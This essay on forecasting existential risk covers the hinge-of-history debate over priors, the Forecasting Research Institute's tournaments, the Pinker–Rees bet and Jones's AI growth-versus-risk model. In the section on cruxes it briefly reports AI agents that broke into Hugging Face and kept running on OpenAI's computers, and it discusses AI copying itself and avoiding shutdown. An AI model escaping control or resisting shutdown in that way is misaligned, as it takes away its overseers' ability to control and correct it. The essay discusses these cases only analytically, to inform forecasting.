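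Optimists should apply the same check to their own arguments. Someone who concludes from eighty years without a world war that such wars are over should consider that a European could have concluded the same in 1913. Nearly a century had passed since Napoleon's defeat without a war that drew in all the great powers. Trade had grown enormously, and many educated people thought it had made a general war irrational. An optimist who thinks the European would have been wrong to feel safe needs to name a protection that exists now but didn't then. Nuclear deterrence is one candidate, but trade is not, because it was already extensive in 1913.

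## How likely it is in advance that the present century is decisive

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. He later called the present "the hinge of history" because people would soon have far greater powers to change the world and themselves, and would survive their most dangerous period only if they acted wisely. The hinge of history claim is that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Studies of chronocentrism show that people often misjudge their own times, but they do not show how likely this claim was before anyone looked at the evidence.

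Parfit gave almost no argument for his claim that we live at the hinge of history. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, made the claim precise enough to test. He measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a unit of resources directly, rather than investing it for later. On this measure, a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing how, was not influential. MacAskill uses the measure to address a practical question, whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it. An investment earning 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so today's opportunities would have to be exceptionally good to justify spending now.

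MacAskill describes two views on which the present might be the hinge of history, meaning its most influential time. On the "Time of Perils" view, named after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it, and the risk will fall if they survive this period. On the "Value Lock-In" view, which he associates mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, some technology will soon let whoever controls it set the values that govern the rest of the future. The usual candidate is AI far more intelligent than people. MacAskill thinks the present may well be unusually influential, but argues that it probably isn't the hinge.

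### A random sample of everyone who will ever live

MacAskill takes his prior from the *self-sampling assumption*. Before considering evidence about their own position, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The prior probability of being among the top m of n people in any respect is then m/n. A person in Scotland, for example, should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its hundred funniest people. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If people settle even a small part of the galaxy, the chance could be 1 in a million trillion.

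The arithmetic is easier with centuries. If civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries, the prior that this one is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. Evidence changes it by the usual rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The prior odds here are 1 to 9,999, and a posterior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Reaching that posterior therefore requires a Bayes factor of 9,999/9, or about 1,100.

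For comparison, MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The case for the hinge consists mostly of informal arguments about events that haven't happened, and he doubts that these arguments can provide much stronger evidence than such a trial.

He thinks the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. The chance of shuffling a pack of cards into any particular order is about 1 in 10^68, yet people rightly believe the order they see. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce perfect order, suit by suit, as any other sequence, but a pack in perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect their reasoning, because faulty reasoning is far more common than living at that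 time.

### Whether any evidence could be that strong

Evidence can supply a Bayes factor of 1,100. If several observatories independently tracked a ten-kilometre asteroid and agreed that it would hit the Earth in 2090, the chance that they were all wrong would be tiny. Arguments that a century is decisive are much less reliable than such observations. If people in 1 ordinary century out of 100 would find equally convincing evidence that their own century was decisive, finding such evidence can't supply a Bayes factor above 100. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the posterior is then at most about 1%.

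The figure of 1 in 100 comes from an earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He considers the figure generous to those who believe this century is decisive, since people could have thought the same of their own time during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution or either world war.

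History alone can't establish a much lower rate of false alarms. Even if none of the last 100 centuries had looked decisive to the people living in it, we could conclude only that the rate is below about 3%, by the rule of three, which guarantees a Bayes factor of only about 33. A factor of 1,100 would require a reason to think today's evidence is different in kind, for example because it rests on a mechanism that engineers can test.

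However, MacAskill raises his own estimate substantially on informal evidence. His post starts from a prior of 1 in 100,000 and ends with a probability between 0.1% and 1%, which he calls "very made-up and very unstable". That implies a Bayes factor of roughly 100 to 1,000, based on broad considerations such as that humanity is early in its history, lives on one planet and is growing unusually fast. If these can justify such a large update, it is hard to rule out in advance that a specific argument about AI or engineered viruses could add another factor of ten.

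### Whether later people will be better placed to act

MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on the prior:

- People's influence has been rising over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
- Knowledge and opportunities will probably keep growing.
- So people in the future will probably be more influential than people today.

MacAskill compares the present with 1600, when a well-educated European believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of straw. Such a person knew nothing of most threats to human survival, could have done little about them, and held moral views that most people now find appalling. He would rather that person had passed any money on to us. He thinks this also applies, though less clearly, to people in 1970, who had not heard of nuclear winter. People in 2200 may likewise wish that we had passed our money on to them.

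The recent part of this trend is doubtful. Commenters on the forum post pointed out that Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had discussed the dangers of machine intelligence, and that people worried about germ warfare early in the twentieth century. MacAskill conceded that he had overstated how little people knew. One commenter argued that 1960 may have been a much better time than the present to work on such risks, because hardly anyone was doing so and the first few people in a field usually achieve more than the thousandth.

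In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) raises a more basic objection. MacAskill tracks the value of spending over time, but someone deciding whether to wait needs to compare spending with investing. Suppose a sum spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1900, 2 in 1960 and 4 today, and investing it would have done the same amount of good at each date. Spending has become steadily more valuable, but there was never a reason to wait.

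Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he seems to count shaping the values of one's era as direct spending. If investing means using resources to benefit the far future, everything MacAskill recommends is investing. The rising trend also implies that the present is the most influential time so far, which would be very unlikely if we were a random sample of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived.

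For a risk forecaster, the main limitation is that a rising trend in knowledge doesn't show how likely it is that there will be people in 2200 to use what has been learned.

### Averaging over short and long futures

Mogensen's reply to the argument from priors starts with how MacAskill defines the claim that the present is decisive. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will live after us, whereas Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

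The obvious repair is to assume only that the *expected* number of future people is vast. But then the tiny prior disappears. If N is the number of centuries still to come, counting this one, the prior that this is the most influential of them is the average of 1/N over all the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that 10,000 remain. The average is about 9,000 centuries, which suggests a prior of 1 in 9,000. The correct calculation is

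0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10%

The prior is about 900 times higher because, if this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential one left. In Mogensen's example, the present generation has a 10% chance of being the last. The prior of being among the million most influential people still to live is then at least one in 100,000, rather than one in a million trillion.

William Kiely had made a similar point under the forum post. MacAskill accepted it, but replied that being the most influential person in a world that soon ends matters much less than being so in a world with a vast future, so people deciding what to do should consider only worlds with vast futures, where the prior is still tiny. Kiely answered that people's choices may determine which kind of world they live in. If humanity fails to get past some danger, its future will be short even though the people who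 failed could have made it long.

Kiely's argument seems stronger, at least for assessing risk, because ignoring the worlds that end soon removes the disaster from the calculation. Still, the corrected prior is not evidence that the risk is high, because nearly all of the 10% in the example is the chance of extinction that we assumed at the start.

### Ord's prior for early centuries

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in the forum discussion that a prior should favour early centuries, because extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, and an early occurrence prevents a later one. As an illustration, he applied Laplace's rule to the roughly 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, assuming no such event has happened yet. This gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance for the next century, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 4,000.

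Ord prefers to count people rather than years, because more people means more opportunities for something decisive to happen. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. On that basis, his chance for the coming century is about 5% with Laplace's rule and 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior. The choice of prior then matters more than most of the evidence:

| Prior | Bayes factor needed for a 10% posterior | Posterior after a Bayes factor of 100 |
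|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (Ord, counting people) | 2 | 84% |
| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, counting centuries) | 220 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill's post) | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill's paper) | 11 million | 0.0001% |

MacAskill replied that he and Ord were assigning priors to different claims. Ord's is about whether a decisive event will happen this century, while his own is about whether people today are the most influential ever. He also raised several problems with using Laplace's rule for his claim:

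- The first person ever to live would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow.
- With exactly three people, the probabilities that each is the most influential add up to only ¾, although one of them must be.
- The answer depends on the starting date. Counting from the Industrial Revolution gives about 22% for the next century, counting from the first civilisations about 2%, and counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about 0.005%.

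Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the future population is radically unknown or where an early event rules out later ones. He meant the exact figures as an illustration, and his main claim was that the prior should fall over time. He objected that MacAskill's approach would make extinction in the next century almost impossible whatever the evidence.

Measured in centuries, Ord's prior gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that no decisive event would have happened by now. He acknowledged that this "reflects poorly on the prior" but didn't quite rule the prior out. MacAskill suggested that such a long wait should shift people towards much lower rates of decisive events. The same difficulty arises with any survival record, where the answer comes largely from the imaginary events in the prior.

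MacAskill's uniform prior is also hard to reconcile with history. Suppose humanity lasts a million centuries and the first trip to the Moon is equally likely to happen in any of them. The chance that it happens in the first 2,000 or so is about 0.2%, yet it did. One commenter cited this example, along with the rise of the modern world within 10,000 years of the start of farming, as strong evidence against such a dogmatic prior. Someone replied that early events count against the uniform prior only if they were more important than whatever comes later, which is the point in dispute.

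Another commenter pointed out that priors like Ord's err in the other direction, because they make it very unlikely that these events would take so long. The commenter also distinguished *firsts* from *mosts*. The first year with anyone called Steve should come fairly early, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. The Moon landing was a first, so it is a poor test of a prior about the most influential century. Extinction is also a first, which is a good reason not to use MacAskill's uniform prior for it.

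### Growth that cannot last

Some facts about the present are unusual no matter who measures them or when. Robin Hanson pointed out in 2009 that economic growth can't continue for long at anything like the current rate, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument for the hinge of history hypothesis. At 2% a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of about 10^86 in ten thousand years. That would be 10^19 times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy.

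Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the same argument on his blog, Cold Takes. He adds that if growth speeds up again as it has before, people could reach the limits of what is possible within this century. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but argues that transformative AI within decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. In an email published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he describes such broad arguments as mainly a way to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof", rather than as proof themselves.

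Fast economic growth lowers the burden of proof for the claim that this century is decisive. Growth of 2% or more a year can continue for at most about 100 more centuries, so if civilisation lasts a million centuries, we live in a very unusual part of it. MacAskill suggests that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth should also see at least a 10% chance that it falls within these ten thousand years. He also sees a reason to expect it to fall in a period of fast growth, because people who invent things faster are more likely to come across a critical technology.

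But spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives each only 0.1%. The argument applies to the era as a whole, so singling out the present century would take further evidence. If fast growth could last only five more centuries, each would get 2%, so the estimate depends heavily on how soon fast growth ends. If Karnofsky is right about acceleration, the era would be shorter, while MacAskill cites signs that growth in the richest economies is already slowing.

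The measure also has weaknesses. An economy can grow without using more matter or energy. American output, for example, rose by about 50% over twenty years with no rise in energy use, though it's still hard to imagine what 10^19 world economies per atom would mean. MacAskill adds that rapid change may reduce people's influence, because long-term plans work best when the world is predictable. A very large transformation also need not be the decisive one. If nine more revolutions as large as industrialisation follow the one AI brings, any of the ten could matter most.

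Living on a single planet is another feature that doesn't depend on the observer's date. One disaster could reach everyone, and each person controls a larger share of resources than anyone could in a civilisation spread across the stars. However, MacAskill expects a second planet to offer little protection against a hostile superintelligent AI, and people may stay on Earth for thousands more years.

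### Dangerous centuries and influential ones

A century can be very dangerous without being the most influential, because the next century may be even more dangerous or people may be unable to reduce the danger. An influential century also need not be especially dangerous. MacAskill's post lists the writing of the American constitution and the rise of the major world religions among past candidates for the most influential time.

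A forecaster can go wrong by applying the low prior probability that this century is the most important in history to a direct estimate of extinction risk. If a careful study of AI or engineered viruses puts the chance of extinction this century at 1%, it would be a mistake to multiply that by 1 in 10,000 because this century is unlikely to be the most important. The estimate doesn't depend on the century's rank, just as an engineer can estimate a 1% chance that a dam will fail this year without showing that this is the most important year in the dam's history.

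Hoping for a long future is also a poor reason to lower the estimate of this century's extinction risk. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million centuries, humanity needs an average extinction risk of about 1 in 1.4 million per century. If the risk this century is 1 in 1,000, later risks must average about 1,400 times lower to give humanity that chance. People know more about present dangers than about the next million centuries, so they should usually revise their hopes for the future before they revise their estimate of today's risk.

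The debate gives forecasters good reason to be suspicious of superlatives. Saying that this century carries a 1% risk of extinction requires evidence about this century, while saying that no later century will matter as much also requires evidence about all the later ones, and nobody has much of that. A forecaster who makes the stronger claim should say which claim the prior applies to, and estimate how often an equally persuasive case would appear in an ordinary century. If the answer is 1 in 50, the case can multiply the prior odds by at most 50.

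## Using forecasts from people who disagree

A forecaster who has chosen a prior and weighed the evidence can still compare the result with other people's estimates. This helps a lot with inflation or elections, because forecasters soon find out when they are wrong. Forecasters of human extinction don't get that kind of correction. Careful people who have studied the subject give estimates that differ by a factor of six in one study and by a factor of more than a hundred in another.

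### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, tested whether argument could narrow such gaps. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Roughly half were *superforecasters*, people who had proved accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments. The others were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, climate change or disease.

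Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants both for their own accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate.

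Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that most of the prize money therefore went to people for other things, such as persuading other participants and forecasting smaller events that might lead to a disaster, like a limited nuclear exchange. Organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which means paying people for correctly guessing what other participants would say. They can check these guesses at once, but the method rewards people for predicting a group's opinion even when the group is wrong.

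The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. By that standard even the Black Death may not have been a catastrophe, because it killed people over several decades. The tournament's main paper, Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), gives these median estimates for the period to 2100:

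| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters mostly agreed where there was a good record to work from. They gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. For natural plagues, the historical rate implied a chance of about 20% by 2100, which the experts lowered to 8% and the superforecasters to 4% to allow for modern medicine. They disagreed much more about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or a disaster caused by AI.

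Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

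The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because worried people would also make them if they thought the danger was decades away. Misjudging other people's forecasts is more clearly a mistake. But the forecasters could have failed to converge without anyone reasoning badly. People with different priors still disagree widely about the risk of nuclear war after 80 years without one, and the evidence about AI in 2022 was no more decisive.

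The discussions also had practical faults. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. He thought the organisers had spread the arguments too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. ChatGPT came out shortly after the tournament ended, but when the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their forecasts.

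The estimates also depended heavily on who took part. In summer 2022, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a similar global catastrophe at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Astral Codex Ten suggests the figure was higher because Metaculus is especially popular with people who already worry about such risks. Both groups included skilled forecasters, so an estimate attributed only to "forecasters" means little.

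### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Four of the questions were about AI, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
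|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly these results favour the experts depends on whether they count as four surprises or one. If the results were independent, the product of the ratios in the four rows would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved, and anyone who underestimated that would have got all four wrong. Counted as a single surprise of typical size, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right ratio is probably closer to the lower figure.

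The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a readiness to expect big changes rather than a better understanding of technology.

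Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two very simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat the trend formula.

This result supports extrapolation and is consistent with how well Farmer and Lafond's rule predicted technology costs. However, the formulas scored well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicts no disaster scores perfectly every year until one happens. The results on the 38 questions are therefore evidence for extrapolating slow-moving quantities, but they provide barely any evidence about extrapolation for catastrophes. On AI, assuming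 that test scores would stay at their 2022 level would have been less accurate than either group's forecasts.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' views of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither side of the debate about AI risk can therefore use the superforecasters' good records, or their misses on AI progress, to support or discredit their low estimates of extinction.

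The lack of correlation is fairly weak evidence. Thirty-eight questions, several closely related, measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes any real correlation look smaller than it is. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, which will allow a better test.

### Why faster AI need not mean more dangerous AI

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this implies that they also underestimated AI risk only if their low risk estimates came mostly from expecting slow progress. The tournament's organisers checked this in a follow-up survey. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. When the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, would exist by 2070, the median rose to 1%.

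The assumption nearly tripled their estimate, to 1%, so expectations about progress do affect the forecast. But 1% is still only a third of the experts' 3%, which would probably also rise under the same assumption. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what AGI would do once it existed.

An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is a product of several probabilities. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, a 5% chance that it would then turn against people, and a 10% chance that it would then succeed in killing nearly everyone. Multiplying these gives 0.4%. Raising the first number to 100% increases the result only to 0.5%, while raising the second to 40% instead increases it to 3.2%. Test scores are evidence mainly about the first number. They could also affect the others, since faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe, but that link has to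 be argued for separately.

The same institute now surveys a standing panel of experts on AI, along with superforecasters. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

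In 2026 the superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. A forecaster may reasonably move the panel's dates earlier for that reason. But those dates are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and nobody can derive a probability of disaster from them.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

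In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study with people who disagreed even more. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

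At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the concerned participants' median had fallen to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress don't seem to explain it either. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, yet their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly 170.

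The two groups disagreed about what would come afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The reference-class problem arose here too, since sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the record of more intelligent species driving others extinct. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

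The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This suggests that few sceptics think advanced AI is safe, but it doesn't show that the groups agree about extinction, because the question covered many more outcomes as well as many more years. Many sceptics thought even their own low estimates for this century were worryingly high.

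The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics generally did not find theory persuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations. Concerned participants would worry less if years passed without such abilities appearing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so that incident doesn't clearly settle the question.

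The effects were small. The researchers expected one of the top cruxes to close the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or 5%. An invented example shows why the figure is so low:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that the abilities appear by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| Estimate if they appear | 24% | 0.8% |
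| Estimate if they do not | 14% | 0.04% |

Each person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold if the abilities appeared and if they didn't, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. If the abilities appear, the sceptic's estimate of the risk rises nearly sevenfold, yet the gap between forecasters widens from about 20 percentage points to 23. If the abilities don't appear, the gap narrows to 14 points.

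The groups also mostly wanted different evidence. The most useful questions for the concerned participants were about research on making AI systems follow human intentions, while those for the sceptics were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Progress on one group's questions would often not change the other group's views. Evidence about near-term economic effects, which get a lot of attention in public debate, would not change either group's views much.

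The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. It is better evidence about how such disagreements work, and it suggests that more debate of the same kind would achieve little before 2030.

### The bet between Pinker and Rees

A bet seems to offer a cleaner test, because both sides agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. On the website Long Bets, Martin Rees predicted that a single event of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Casualties were meant to include people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died. Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with the $400 stake to go to charity.

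Rees and Pinker set out their reasons in Rees's *Wagering on catastrophe* (New Statesman, 2021). Rees argued that biotechnology needs only small, widely available equipment, that no government can enforce rules on it everywhere, and that most of the risk comes from rare extreme events. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought that any specific, extreme kind of event that had never happened was unlikely.

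Governments had confirmed at least half a million deaths from COVID-19 by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so the pandemic easily passed the bet's threshold. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

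In 2022 Rees and Pinker settled on a rule, which they took from a Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who himself favours the laboratory explanation, Rees would win if at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. That did not happen, so Pinker won under the rule.

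Yet Pinker told Ridley shortly before the deadline that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) accepted that his winning "does not resolve the scientific question". The rule for settling the bet depended on what health agencies were willing to say, and several of those listed, including China's, had good reasons to say nothing.

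Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. In January 2025, weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). Its view wouldn't have counted anyway, because the CIA isn't a public health agency. In June 2025 an advisory group to the WHO concluded that the available evidence suggested an animal origin, though the WHO's head said all hypotheses must remain under consideration. Most of the group's members made the same case in *COVID’s origins*, published in Nature. The White House has since endorsed the laboratory explanation on a web page that presents no new scientific study, according to Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (2026).

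A forecaster can use the case without picking a winner. Applied to the 18 years from 2003 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a yearly chance of such a biological disaster of 1/20, or 5%, if COVID-19 was natural, and 2/20, or 10%, if it came from a laboratory. With Pinker's probability of 0.6 for a leak, the weighted average is 8%. Someone who gives a leak only a 20% chance gets 6%. Much of each figure comes from the prior, but recording the event as a plain "no" because Pinker won would discard information.

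Better wording can make a bet easier to settle. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Colburn, the pessimist, can spend the money before any disaster, and nobody is likely to dispute the result. But ignoring interest, the terms favour Colburn only if he puts the chance of the world ending by then at more than 50%. Someone who puts it at 5% should be very alarmed but should still refuse the bet, so a win for Caplan would be almost no evidence against that person's view.

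Tournaments have the same trouble with wording. Nick Bostrom will decide the answer to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's question on whether AGI will exist by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Choosing a referee in advance at least avoids a long argument about the result, though people who reject the referee's judgement will learn little from it.

### Combining the forecasts

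Within a group of similar people, the median is a good default. It made the tournament's forecasts more accurate, and one participant who types 50% instead of 0.5% can hardly affect it. It can't remove an error that everyone shares, however. The formula is simplest for an average, which behaves in much the same way. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then for n people

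variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the forecasts of 100 people whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the typical error to a tenth of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to about 71% of one person's, and adding a million more people would barely lower it further. Forecasters who have all learned about AI from the same headlines are closer to the correlated case.

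The median is a poor way to combine forecasts from two opposed camps because it can depend on who is invited. If 11 sceptics all say 0.12% and 11 concerned people all say 20%, inviting one more sceptic makes the median 0.12%, while inviting one more concerned person makes it 20%. It is better to report each camp's median and state how much weight each camp deserves. A policymaker who thinks the camps are equally likely to be right should use about 10%, and one who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right should use about 2%.

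Whoever publishes the combined figure should also publish the spread of estimates, the number of people who gave them, and how the organisers found those people. A median of 3% from people who all say between 2% and 4% is a different finding from the same median with answers between 0.01% and 60%. When the spread is wide, a slightly different group might have given a very different figure, but that is no reason to ignore the forecast.

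Each forecaster should also give reasons, broken into steps where possible, and name early signs that would change the estimate. These answers must be consistent. If a forecaster's estimate is 10%, and they think a warning sign is as likely to appear as not and would go to 15% if it did, they must be willing to drop to 5% if it doesn't. Someone who would raise their estimate after bad news but not lower it after good news should already have a higher estimate.

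Reading the reasons behind a forecast also helps a forecaster decide how far to defer to it. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group in the tournament. He lowered it only to between 20% and 25%, largely because the superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, didn't impress him. A bad argument deserves less weight, but people usually find their opponents' arguments less impressive than their own, so a forecaster should ask someone from the other side to state the case before discounting it.

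A forecaster's past accuracy should count on questions similar to the ones they got right. A group that predicted AI test scores well for 2025 has earned some trust about test scores for 2027. It has earned much less about extinction by 2100, where forecasters' accuracy in the tournament had no link to their estimates. If one group does clearly better on the questions due in 2030, that will be a good reason to prefer its forecasts for 2035, but only a slight reason to adopt its estimate for the end of the century.

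## From a probability of disaster to a decision

Two policymakers can agree that a new technology has a 1% yearly chance of ending civilisation and still choose opposite policies. They may disagree about how much people would gain from it and whether anyone could correct a mistake. One may expect it to double incomes within a decade, and think people could switch it off at the first sign of trouble. The other may expect modest gains and think nobody could withdraw it.

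### How much risk growth can justify

Economists often compare income with risks to life by asking how much money people would give up for a slightly lower chance of dying. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this to AI. In his simplest model, society runs a powerful AI for some number of years, T. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. When society switches it off, both the growth and the danger stop. If u(c) is the value, or utility, of living for a year with consumption c, and being dead counts as zero, then expected welfare is proportional to

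e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to utility. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c) altogether. So society should continue as long as g × c × u′(c) is greater than δ × u(c), or

g > δ × v, where v = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

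With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the benefit is 10% and the loss is 6%, so society should start. With a 2% yearly risk, the loss is 12%, and society should never start. The decision changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones says his 1% and 2% figures are made up, and no forecaster could reliably tell them apart.

How long to continue depends on how fast v rises as people get richer. Under *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, which economists describe as a risk aversion of 1. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Jones gets these results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk:

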